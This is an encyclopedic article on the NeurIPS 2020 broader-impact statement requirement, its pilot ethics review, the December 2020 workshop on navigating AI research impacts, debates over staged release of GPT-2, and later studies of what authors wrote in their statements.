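# The NeurIPS 2020 workshop "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research" and the broader-impact requirement it examined

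## What NeurIPS asked of authors in 2020, and why it was disputed

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly meeting where machine-learning researchers present peer-reviewed papers. In 2020 it became one of the first large AI conferences to require authors to include a broader impact statement, a section on the effects their work might have on society. It also began sending a few papers to reviewers chosen for their knowledge of ethics. A one-day online workshop at that year's conference, "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research", examined both measures on 12 December 2020.

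Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so those who select NeurIPS papers have some power over careers. Kahn (2019), in *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I*, called the meeting the premier annual event for AI researchers and put that year's attendance at more than 13,000. Lin and Wang (2021), in *Report of NeurIPS 2020*, reported that the conference accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions in 2020, about one in five.

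Four program chairs ran the 2020 selection, with senior area chairs and area chairs under them. Area chairs first screened out papers with little chance of acceptance. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer then took four to six of the remaining papers, scored them from 1 to 10 and wrote comments without knowing who the authors were. Authors had a week in August to reply. After the reviewers discussed each paper, the area chair made an initial decision with a senior area chair, and the program chairs settled the final list in September.

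### The 2018 proposal

In March 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors had already proposed using peer review to bring out the harms of computing research. They published the proposal as a blog post for the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society. They later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that computer scientists routinely justify their work by its benefits and leave out the damage, and compared this to doctors writing up a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

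As a remedy, they proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with citations supporting each claimed effect. They offered a rough starting test for "reasonable": authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant press coverage.

Hecht and colleagues proposed that if a paper would do more harm than good, its authors should name further research or policy that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If no such argument was available, they would still publish the paper, but they wanted the field to count a record of antisocial projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion. They wanted reviewers to reject a paper that misrepresented its impacts by leaving out the harms. One of their examples is an imaginary health paper that predicts illness from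 social media data and never discusses privacy. Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, called the proposal controversial and reported Hecht's warning that the public might otherwise come to see computing as it sees the oil and tobacco industries.

The disputes that followed the proposal may have helped turn it from a blog post into a rule. At NeurIPS 2019 one group presented software that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, objected that the work treated gender as a physical trait, would probably fail more often for trans people, and could be used for surveillance. Quartz listed two other disputed projects: a system from Microsoft and Beihang University that generated fake comments on news stories, and a Harrisburg University tool meant to predict from a face whether someone would commit a crime. The Harrisburg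 dispute began some months after NeurIPS announced its rule, so it could have influenced only the later debate. The comment generator is more likely to have been a cause. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute and later one of the workshop's organizers, suggested in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that the new rules might be a response to papers of that kind.

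### The wording of the rule

The new requirement appeared in February 2020. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and added that they "should take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes." Ofer (2020) copied the passage onto the forum LessWrong on 24 February, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. The wording there is identical, so the chairs evidently did not change the passage when they later revised the submission dates.

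Submissions could have up to eight pages of content. The statement, like the references, did not count toward that limit, so nobody had to cut a proof or an experiment to make room for it.

In February Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that broader-impact statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, because they might otherwise reveal the authors' identities. The chairs changed this before reviewing began and required authors to include the statement in the version that reviewers saw. The review form asked whether the authors had "adequately addressed" broader impact, and reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially.

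NeurIPS gave authors little help with writing the statement. Its FAQ for authors (NeurIPS, 2020) allowed anyone whose work was "very theoretical", or too general to have a particular application in view, to write that the discussion was not applicable. The chairs supplied a sentence they could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". A statement containing nothing more is an opt-out. For everyone else, the chairs suggested a few sentence openings, covering benefits, negative consequences and what might follow if the system failed. They set no length and did not define "adequately".

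For further guidance, the chairs referred authors to unofficial guides: the 2018 proposal, a later blog post by Hecht with suggestions for NeurIPS authors, and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford. They also linked one published paper as an example. The exemption for general work is odd, because a method that isn't tied to a particular application often has many. An author who took the exemption literally could say nothing about the impacts of the kind of research that is used most widely.

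### How the ethics review worked

The ethics review was a separate process, based on a different question in the review form. Reviewers had to say whether a submission raised potential ethical concerns, such as data that reinforced unfair bias or a primary purpose of harm or injury. Under the guidelines, they had to keep this answer separate from their score. The ethics review of a flagged submission continued only if the area chair shared the reviewer's concern.

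Only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went on to the ethics reviewers, according to the program chairs' account, reproduced in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The 22 reviewers had expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness, and an ethics advisor, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, led the process. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) later described it as a pilot.

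Thirteen papers reached that stage. The chairs rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, leaving the area chairs to make the final decision on those seven once the final versions were submitted. Some authors had to rewrite the broader impact section with a clearer discussion of risks and ways to reduce them. Others had to change the paper itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs' account doesn't include an outcome for the other two, which were presumably accepted without conditions.

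Thirteen of 9,467 submissions is a little over one in a thousand. The count excludes flagged papers that would have been rejected on technical grounds anyway, so it is a poor measure of how often reviewers were worried.

### Could a paper fail on ethical grounds?

Descriptions of the 2020 rules seem to conflict on whether a submission could be rejected over its broader impacts. The FAQ stated that no submission could be rejected "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section." But a *Nature* report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted described an ethics panel whose scrutiny could lead to rejection, and VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported four rejections on ethical grounds.

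A weak impact statement could not by itself get a paper rejected, but an ethical problem in the research could. The chairs had warned in the call for papers that "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality, and they later reported rejecting four papers "because of ethical considerations". Once a paper had been flagged for ethical concerns, a poor statement could also delay its acceptance, as it did for some of the seven papers accepted conditionally.

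This nearly reverses the 2018 proposal. Hecht and colleagues would have rejected papers that did not disclose their harms and published harmful papers that did. NeurIPS would not reject a paper for leaving out its harms, but could reject it for the harms themselves.

The chairs named undue risk of harm and the improper use of data as examples of what reviewers could flag, but their summary did not explain the four decisions. In January 2021, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that without seeing the process he could not tell what criteria had applied. He accepted that there could be legitimate reasons to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics or biased data, but worried that papers would eventually be rejected because reviewers disliked the question or the result.

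### The case for and against

When NeurIPS announced the requirement, the best available evidence of how it might work was the record of related schemes in other fields. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reviews that record. Although the paper is dated two months after the workshop, it draws mainly on these older schemes and hardly at all on the impact statements written for NeurIPS. Carolyn Ashurst had co-written the Oxford guide to which NeurIPS referred its authors, and she was one of the workshop's organizers.

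The most familiar of the older schemes is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must usually approve research on human subjects before it starts. An IRB looks at what the study will do to its participants. US regulations tell these boards to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and long-range effects are what a broader impact statement is for. Prunkl and colleagues compared four arrangements:

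| Scheme | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2020 statement | All but very theoretical work | Broad, including later uses | Both | After the research |
| IRBs | Work on human subjects | Narrow, from the research itself | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | After the research |
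| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly good | Before the research |

NeurIPS alone asked about distant effects and required authors to include harmful ones. It also asked after the work was finished, when authors could change little except the text.

The precedents are not very encouraging. Studies of IRBs have found that different boards reach quite different verdicts, even though their task is much better defined. In 2015 the committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM networking conference, considered a paper that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their consent. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a signed note of its ethical concerns at the top, because it had no agreed norm to apply. In the closest parallel, a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list environmental, health and societal risks. Very few of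 them discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth".

Prunkl and colleagues still saw four kinds of benefit. Authors know their methods' limits and likely uses, so they may anticipate problems before regulators or the public can. Early warning gives other people time to work on a fix or change policy. Having to write the section may also make researchers reflect, and over the years steer some of them towards different projects. A large body of statements could help coordination by showing where the field agrees and disagrees about a risk. Hecht had told Quartz that people who must keep presenting the harms of their work will start to choose other work.

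Prunkl and colleagues also gave a longer list of possible harms. Statements might be vague, biased or speculative. A short compulsory section might trivialize ethics by suggesting that a paragraph written near a deadline is enough to foresee a technology's consequences. A statement that overlooked the main danger might falsely reassure readers, and authors who found the exercise pointless might come to resent the whole subject. Company researchers had a particular reason to play down risks that involved their employer's business. Prunkl and colleagues also complained that NeurIPS had never explained precisely what the statements were for, which would make it hard to judge later whether they had worked.

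They also feared that the rule would polarize the field, and there were early signs of this. Under Ofer's post in February, one commenter called the requirement "wokeness gone wild", while another thought it a small win even if many authors only padded their papers. Days after the conference, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the political complaint at length in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (Domingos, 2020). Joe Redmon, who created the widely used object-detection system YOLO, had already given up computer vision research over its possible uses. Redmon told other researchers that almost no work on facial recognition would get published if people took broader impact seriously. Redmon meant this as support for the rule, but an opponent could use the same remark against it.

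The strongest objection was about expertise. Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, predicted "trivialization of important issues" and thought the subject should be left to people who study it. The organizers of the NeurIPS (2020) workshop acknowledged on its page that judging impacts may require different skills and the involvement of people outside the field. Prunkl and colleagues noted that nobody would ask an ethicist to certify that an algorithm is computationally feasible.

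Raji answered that leaving impact to specialists is "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher", since industry puts results to use so quickly. Hecht and colleagues had argued in 2018 that researchers already predict effects on society whenever they promise benefits in an introduction or a grant application, and nobody tells them they lack the training for that. Many of the harms were also easy to foresee. It had been obvious for years, for example, that self-driving cars could put drivers out of work.

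That reply is convincing for a paper with a visible use, and it refutes the idea that authors should say nothing. It is much less convincing for a new optimization method, whose author may have no idea how it will be used. It also doesn't address the evidence from the British nanoscientists, who were competent and worked on a fairly definite technology but still did badly without help. Hecht and colleagues expected some boilerplate and thought even that would be better than silence. Grosse feared that the exercise would trivialize the subject, but he was writing in February, months before the first statements came in. Prunkl and colleagues report that several referees later complained on social media about the statements' quality. The ethics reviewers could do little to fill the gap in expertise because they saw only thirteen papers, and the other authors had only the FAQ and a few blog posts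 to help them.

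## The workshop of 12 December 2020 and its discussion of responsible publication

By December 2020, AI researchers had been arguing about the impact statement for ten months, much of the time on social media. Rosie Campbell, one of the workshop's organizers, explained in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2021) that social media doesn't always allow "productive disagreement" on such a nuanced subject, so the organizers gave most of the day to panels. The programme ran from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time and included six one-hour panels. Attendees could comment and ask questions by text chat.

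Campbell worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies. Its members also include universities and other non-profits. The other organizers were Carolyn Ashurst of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford; Deborah Raji, who had moved to Mozilla; Solon Barocas of Microsoft; and Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

In the call for papers on the NeurIPS 2020 workshop's website, the organizers invited case studies, surveys and position papers of up to four pages. They asked whether measures such as the impact statement improve outcomes for society or protect vulnerable people, and how older high-risk fields like nuclear energy and synthetic biology had handled oversight. They also asked who is best placed to foresee the effects of research, and whether the AI field's lack of diversity makes it overlook harms. They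 invited alternatives to current publication practice, such as "gated or staged release".

Campbell counted 15 accepted papers, though the published list has 14. Their subjects ranged from audits of government AI to fairness in India, and some examined the new impact statements. The authors had much less time in the programme than the panelists. They recorded talks of five to seven minutes for attendees to watch over lunch, then spent an hour talking to visitors in GatherTown, a video-chat service where users move around a map. The programme committee had 30 members, among them Alex Hanna, who had objected to the voice-to-face project a year earlier, and Carina Prunkl, who led the review of older ethics schemes.

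### The keynote and the panels

Days before the workshop, Google had forced out one of the listed panelists, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. *A.I. needs to get real* (Kahn, 2020) described a clash with managers over the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, the subject of one of the workshop's panels. Google employees called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", VentureBeat reported, and some researchers refused to review Google's papers until the company dealt with their grievances. The workshop's programme still lists Gebru under Google, where four other panelists worked full-time or part-time. The organizers had planned to discuss what researchers and conferences should do about risky papers, but this dispute was about an employer's intervention.

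The speakers' remarks on this and other subjects survive mainly on video. Campbell's account lists the sessions without summarizing them, and the conference's pages for the panels have no transcripts and at most a one-line abstract. The programme shows which questions the organizers chose for the hour-long panels, but not what the panelists concluded. It also doesn't show what Hanna Wallach of Microsoft said in her half-hour keynote. The recording, Wallach and Campbell's *Morning keynote* (2020), has neither an abstract nor a more specific title.

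The opening panel was about peer review. It included Brent Hecht, who had led the 2018 proposal; Iason Gabriel, who had just run the NeurIPS ethics review; Sarah Brown of the University of Rhode Island; and Heather Douglas, a philosopher at Michigan State University who has written on the moral responsibilities of scientists. The stated subject of *Ethical oversight in the peer review process* (Brown, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) was measures such as impact statements "and their effectiveness".

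Raji chaired the next two panels. The panel on harms from AI research included Vinay Prabhu, who co-wrote a critique of large image datasets, and Jake Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. Metcalf had written with Kate Crawford about whether people become research subjects when someone studies data a company collected in the ordinary course of business. The programme lists another panelist, Sherry Stanley, under Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where researchers hire people for small tasks such as labelling images. Discussions of AI's effects often leave these workers out because they are harmed before there is any system to deploy.

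Raji's other panel began as a discussion of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. In the conference schedule, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) still lists it as "Predictive Policing: Should researchers engage?" The final title was *How should researchers engage with controversial applications of AI?* (Koepke, O'Neil and colleagues). The new title covers more subjects but leaves out the question of whether researchers should engage at all. Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, took part with Tawana Petty of Stanford and Cynthia Rudin of Duke. The programme also lists Logan Koepke and Shawn Bushway, but Campbell's account does not mention them, so they may not have appeared.

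After an afternoon panel on language models, Barocas chaired the last two panels. In the first, Gebru was due to discuss how to anticipate and reduce risks with Ashley Casovan of AI Global, Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project. Ovadya had co-written a 2019 paper on how to reduce the risk of misuse when releasing research on synthetic media, such as fake video. The closing panel was about what the rest of the research system could do. Its speakers were Josh Greenberg of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds research, Liesbeth Venema of the journal *Nature*, Ben Zevenbergen of Google and Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego. Russell then gave the closing remarks.

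### GPT-2 and the release of research in stages

Publication norms are a field's shared expectations about what to publish, when, in how much detail and with what warnings. The organizers approached them through language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text. *Responsible publication* (Brundage, McCann and colleagues, 2020) brought together Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Bryan McCann, who had left Salesforce, Colin Raffel and Natalie Schluter, who both split their time between a university and Google Brain, and Zeerak Waseem of the University of Sheffield. Earlier that week, NeurIPS had given one of its three Best Paper awards to OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3.

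The debate that the panel took up had started with the previous model, GPT-2. Brundage co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of it in February 2019. Campbell later explained the case at the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford seminar *Responsible Research and Publication in AI* (2021). GPT-2 continued a user's opening sentence in the same style, whether that of a president's speech or a five-year-old's homework. The results were fairly convincing, and OpenAI worried that people would use the model for spam, targeted phishing and fake news.

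So OpenAI used a staged release. It published a smaller, less capable version first and planned to watch how people used it, put safeguards in place, and then repeat the process with larger versions. It published the largest version that November.

Gated release restricts who gets the work, for example by giving code only to people whom the developer has vetted. While its largest model was unpublished, OpenAI also limited access to people it expected not to misuse it. Staged release depends on the early versions giving useful warning, and a model that writes unconvincing text may attract few abusers because it's not much use to them. Gated release depends on the judgment of whoever does the vetting, and it prevents everyone else from checking the results.

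Campbell showed the seminar two reactions to OpenAI's decision. One person wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had set "a new bar for ethics" by thinking ahead about malicious uses and consulting others. Another accused the company of hyping its model, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists who wanted to reproduce the work.

Most people accept some limit on openness. Campbell's example was a recipe for a nuclear bomb made from kitchen supplies, which hardly anyone would want on the internet. Deciding where to set the limit is harder, and biologists have not settled this either. When researchers planned to publish their method for synthesizing horsepox, a relative of smallpox, others objected that the paper might help someone recreate smallpox.

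### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, Campbell's employer, published its advice on these questions in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Campbell led the writing, which drew on two years of meetings, including the workshop. Seven of the workshop's panelists contributed or commented, as did Wallach and the other four organizers. None of the seven had been on the panels on harms or controversial applications, although Raji had chaired both. That may be one reason the advice is mostly about procedures for researchers and their institutions.

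The Partnership on AI made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It wanted researchers to disclose more in their papers, including how large an advance they claim, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing it took. The computing figure helps others reproduce the work and indicates how easily a malicious group could build the same thing. The Partnership also wanted researchers to make discussing consequences a normal part of their work, through seminars or by asking colleagues what could go wrong.

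A broader-impact requirement could easily produce thousands of identical paragraphs. Everyone who improves facial recognition could warn about surveillance. The Partnership on AI suggested that authors write about what their own advance adds and cite someone else's discussion for the rest. A small improvement might then need only a short statement, and a major one a longer discussion. This is sensible for facial recognition but works badly for a major new optimization method. Such a method would call for a long discussion because the contribution is large, yet the Partnership on AI conceded in a footnote that the possible uses of such methods are "combinatorially many". It suggested that closeness to an application should also count, but did not explain what to do when the two criteria conflict.

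Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier, ideally while a team is still choosing its question. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the NeurIPS statement, which came late in the research process. Stanford University has tried a similar approach with its Ethics and Society Review, which requires applicants for certain AI research funding to describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them. Leaders should also commend researchers who point out harms. The Partnership on AI noted that researchers may keep quiet for fear of losing funding, having a paper rejected, or seeing a rival publish first while their paper is held up in review. After Gebru's departure, they could reasonably fear losing their jobs too.

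The Partnership on AI recommended that conferences and journals make two separate judgments. Ordinary peer reviewers should assess how well a paper discusses its consequences, much as they assess how well it discusses earlier research, and count a poor discussion against the paper. A different group, with expertise from several disciplines, should decide whether the risks themselves call for action. The judgments should be separate because authors who expect to be punished for the risks they describe will describe fewer of them.

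NeurIPS had also kept the two questions apart, but the Partnership on AI would have given reviewers more power over the quality of the statement. It wanted the specialist group to look for ways to publish a risky paper before rejecting it, such as removing the most dangerous details, releasing the work in stages, or restricting the code to vetted people.

### The case for openness

The Partnership on AI meant these restrictions for rare cases. For most research, it argued, the responsible course is to publish as widely as possible, so that people can benefit from the work and other researchers can find and study its harms. It also acknowledged that its recommendations could lead reviewers to misjudge harmless work and reject it. Researchers could also feel pressure to avoid basic questions with no obvious social benefit, though such research has produced many of today's benefits.

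The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), in advice to the Partnership on AI's project, pointed out that cryptographers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. Many machine-learning models also have security flaws, which may go unnoticed if outsiders can't inspect the models. This is a good argument for openness about flaws that a developer can fix. It is weaker for a model like GPT-2, where the main worry was that the model would work as intended and people would use it to flood readers with convincing fake text, which a software update can't protect them from.

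Describing risks openly can also cause harm, because a detailed account of how someone might misuse a method could serve as a "roadmap" for doing it. The Partnership on AI suggested that conferences might still require such passages for review but remove them before publication. A company's laboratory may have good reasons to withhold code, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being cautious or protecting a valuable product. The Partnership on AI proposed that authors disclose any edits their employer had made, but admitted that it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

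A conference is also badly placed to release research in stages. Many researchers post their papers online before any reviewer sees them, so the work may already be public by the time a committee recommends delay. In practice the developer decides how to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it announced on its own blog.

### Three kinds of ethical problem

Part of the disagreement about NeurIPS's rule came from its name. The US National Science Foundation had long asked applicants about "broader impacts", generally meaning benefits. According to the Partnership on AI, some NeurIPS authors therefore thought they should explain how their work would help society, while others thought they should discuss only its harms. Others included the treatment of research subjects and the reliability of results.

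Four of the workshop's organizers, all except Russell, tried to clear this up in a paper for a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, wrote that feedback from the workshop's participants had "heavily informed" the article. They divided the ethical problems of machine-learning research into three categories:

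| Category | What can go wrong | Examples | Existing checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research integrity | The findings are unreliable | Invented data, results nobody can reproduce, undisclosed limitations | Peer review, rules on sharing code and data |
| Harms of the research process | Doing the research hurts someone | Subjects who did not consent, badly paid data workers, bystanders near a self-driving car on test | IRBs, data protection and labour law |
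| Downstream consequences | Later use of the research hurts someone | Surveillance, automated disinformation | Impact statements, ethics review at conferences |

The categories matter because a measure that reduces one kind of harm may do nothing about another, or make it worse. For example, Ashurst and colleagues say that methods that protect the privacy of research subjects could enable research that later invades other people's privacy. Suppose a team wants to predict illness from the way people use their phones. It trains a model without seeing any individual's records, which protects the volunteers' privacy, so an IRB approves the study and more people are willing to join. The extra data makes the model more accurate. An insurer then applies the model to customers who never took part and learns things about their health that they had told nobody.

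An IRB would probably miss this, because long-range effects are outside its scope. An author who had learned to think of privacy as consent and data security might miss it too, and write in good faith that the work protects privacy. A reviewer would need to ask whose privacy the author meant.

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that oversight of research's downstream consequences is less developed than peer review or the rules for human subjects. Peer review has had centuries to improve, although machine learning still has trouble with results that nobody can reproduce. Rules for human subjects are decades old, but data workers and bystanders have less protection. For later uses of research, the authors found some measures, such as impact statements, but few institutions had adopted them and there was little agreement on whether or how they should work. The authors assessed how established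 all these measures were and did not test how well they work. Even established procedures can work badly; IRBs, for example, reach inconsistent verdicts.

They also warned against asking too much of researchers. They suggested that an author's responsibility may depend on how close the work is to a real application and how much it makes newly possible. They thought it wrong to make researchers compensate for the absence of laws on the systems that companies deploy. This partly answers the objection about expertise, because it leaves much of the responsibility for distant harms with governments and the companies that apply research.

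Ashurst, Campbell and Ovadya later co-wrote *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The paper called for more studies of how ethics review affects researchers' behaviour, and suggested that conferences new to ethics review might start with a voluntary version, which would give authors less reason to game the process. It also noted that NeurIPS was an odd place for the experiment to start, because it is mainly a conference about methods and theory, where consequences are hardest to predict. The leading computer vision conferences, whose papers are closer to applications, had not yet introduced ethics review.

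## What authors wrote, and what it cost them

Two of the workshop's papers gave early evidence of how authors had responded to the requirement. One reported a survey of researchers, and the other was based on three researchers' reading of a small set of statements. Two larger studies of the final statements followed in 2021. Carolyn Ashurst, one of the workshop's organizers, led the larger of the two, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021).

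### An hour or two of work

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) reported on an anonymous online survey in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They worked at Element AI, a Montreal company, and advertised the survey on social media and in researchers' Slack channels and email lists. Fifty people answered. About 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, and the rest only gave their views. Nearly three-quarters were academics.

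The vast majority of submitting authors spent less than two hours on their statement. Ashurst and colleagues, who later drew on the survey, report that just under half spent less than one hour. Almost half said the task was not challenging.

About 84% wrote the statement only with their co-authors. The other 16% accepted support, asked for help or found some other way of doing it. Ashurst and colleagues cited this 16% as authors who had reached out for support, and thought it might show that the requirement encouraged work with other disciplines. But 16% of 37 is six people, and some of them may not have asked for help.

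Authors had little reason to do more. Over three-quarters of survey respondents believed reviewers had not considered the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 43% were confident their own statement was adequate, perhaps because they thought almost anything would be accepted. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statement had a paper accepted. NeurIPS accepted only about one submission in five, so the respondents were probably an unusually successful group.

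Among respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement, and 44% said it was the right way. The question was only about framing, so someone could dislike the name and still want authors to discuss harms. Some opponents called the requirement a bureaucratic constraint or felt unqualified, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some supporters said the thinking was the most valuable part. Postdocs and mid-career researchers liked the framing more than students and senior researchers did.

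Abuhamad and Rheault collected no demographic information and did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey they come across on social media, so the percentages are rough at best. The most useful result may be that 92% said examples of impact statements would have helped them most.

### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined the broader-impact statements in 35 accepted papers that authors had posted online before the workshop's submission deadline.

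Boyarskaya and colleagues took their central idea from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who described two ways forecasts go wrong. In a failure of nerve, people can't believe that something entirely new is possible. In a failure of imagination, their picture of the future is too simple to capture what will happen. The group thought AI researchers, who now expect AI to solve almost anything, were mainly at risk of a failure of imagination, and suspected this was often why authors missed harms.

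Many of the statements fit this description. One team wrote that its work was academic and posed no foreseeable risks in defence, security and other sensitive fields, as if only those fields could produce serious harm. Others blamed possible harms on careless engineers or malicious users without asking whether their own method made misuse easier. Some treated adoption of their method as a benefit in itself. Other statements were better. One team pointed out that its method could hurt people who earn money by labelling data on crowdsourcing sites, a group that the workshop had included in its panel on harms.

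Some of these judgments draw fine distinctions. Boyarskaya and colleagues approved of a team that called its work mainly theoretical and its impact therefore "difficult to ascertain". They criticized another team for writing that both its work and its likely impact were theoretical. The second team implied that there was little to know, rather than admitting that it didn't know, as the first had. That difference is real, but it is hard to blame authors much for sounding overconfident when NeurIPS itself had suggested similar wording.

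As a remedy, Boyarskaya and colleagues wanted ways of thinking about harm that were specific to each system and its setting, because they considered ordinary checklists too general. An author would start with the people a system might affect, including those who never use it, such as academics whom students rate on Rate My Professors. The author would then consider how much control these people have over the system and how it might harm them, for example by depriving them of an opportunity, reinforcing a stereotype or causing distress.

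This approach would help with general-purpose methods, which authors often presumed to be neutral. Developers first built some sentiment classifiers, which judge the feeling expressed in a text, to assess product reviews. Other people later used such programs to predict suicidal intent, where misreading a message could matter far more than misreading a review. An author who considered only the classifier's accuracy would miss this difference.

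Boyarskaya and colleagues also wanted researchers to consult affected people and outside experts while designing a system and again when dealing with its harms, which would take far more than two hours. They described what a better framework should include but did not build or test one. They did not count how often each fault occurred, and 35 early preprints may not be typical. They also acknowledged a problem described earlier by the technology scholar David Collingridge. Nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is new enough to change easily, and by the time they are obvious, change is expensive. More imagination would only partly help with this.

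### Which harms authors mentioned

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a much larger sample, 300 of the final statements, and sorted them by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, 24% of the statements dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, and 19% with privacy. The environment and interpretability, meaning whether people can understand how a system reaches its output, each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%. The same three researchers also had a paper at the workshop on uncertainty in anticipating harms, according to the Partnership on AI's list.

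The figure for labour is low, given that Hecht and colleagues considered this harm obvious in 2018. Some of the gap is reasonable, since a proof about optimization may not affect anyone's job. But machine-learning researchers already study the most common themes as technical problems, so authors may have written about the harms for which their field had names and methods.

Ashurst and colleagues searched all 1,898 statements for common words and found much the same concerns. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "fairness" 243 times and "surveillance" 79 times. Counting words is cruder than reading the statements, because "bias" also has a statistical meaning and an author who mentions privacy may be warning about a risk or promoting a solution.

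To test whether authors discussed bad outcomes as well as good ones, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", leaving out negated positive words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared in 60% of statements, and synonyms of "limitation" in only 37%.

They called this a crude proxy. For instance, an author may mention healthcare as an obvious benefit without using any positive word, and the count would then understate the tilt towards benefits. The sample of 300 statements also tilts towards benefits, and it is better evidence because people read them. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed only the effects on their technical field.

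### Length and opt-outs

Ashurst and colleagues also measured how much authors wrote. Ashurst had co-written both the Oxford guide and the list of predicted benefits and harms that the study used as its framework, so she was not a neutral observer of the requirement. Her involvement matters more for the study's interpretation than for its counts, which other researchers can check because the team published its dataset.

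The mean statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was 138. Results differed a great deal by subject:

| Main subject | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The researchers assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, then read the 361 shorter ones and classified 185 as opt-outs. They marked 74 statements as ambiguous, such as those that implied the question did not apply but then mentioned a real-world use, and counted 45 of these as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and about 11% if they had counted all of them, so the result doesn't depend much on these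 decisions.

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had excused them. This may be the most encouraging number in the study, but they may have made very little effort, since a few sentences were enough to avoid being counted as an opt-out.

Broader-impact statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that attitudes to ethics might differ and that writing in English may be harder for authors in China, but word counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

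### The GPT-3 statement

The 35 papers on natural language processing, which covers programs that handle human language, had a mean of 340 words per statement, compared with 166 for computer vision papers. One paper shows how easily these averages could mislead a reader into thinking that language researchers wrote twice as much about the effects of their work.

But one of the 35 was OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which had a statement of 4,337 words. The other 34 statements averaged 223 words, about a third more than the mean in computer vision. The GPT-3 statement raises the mean for the whole conference by only about two words, because it is one of 1,898 statements.

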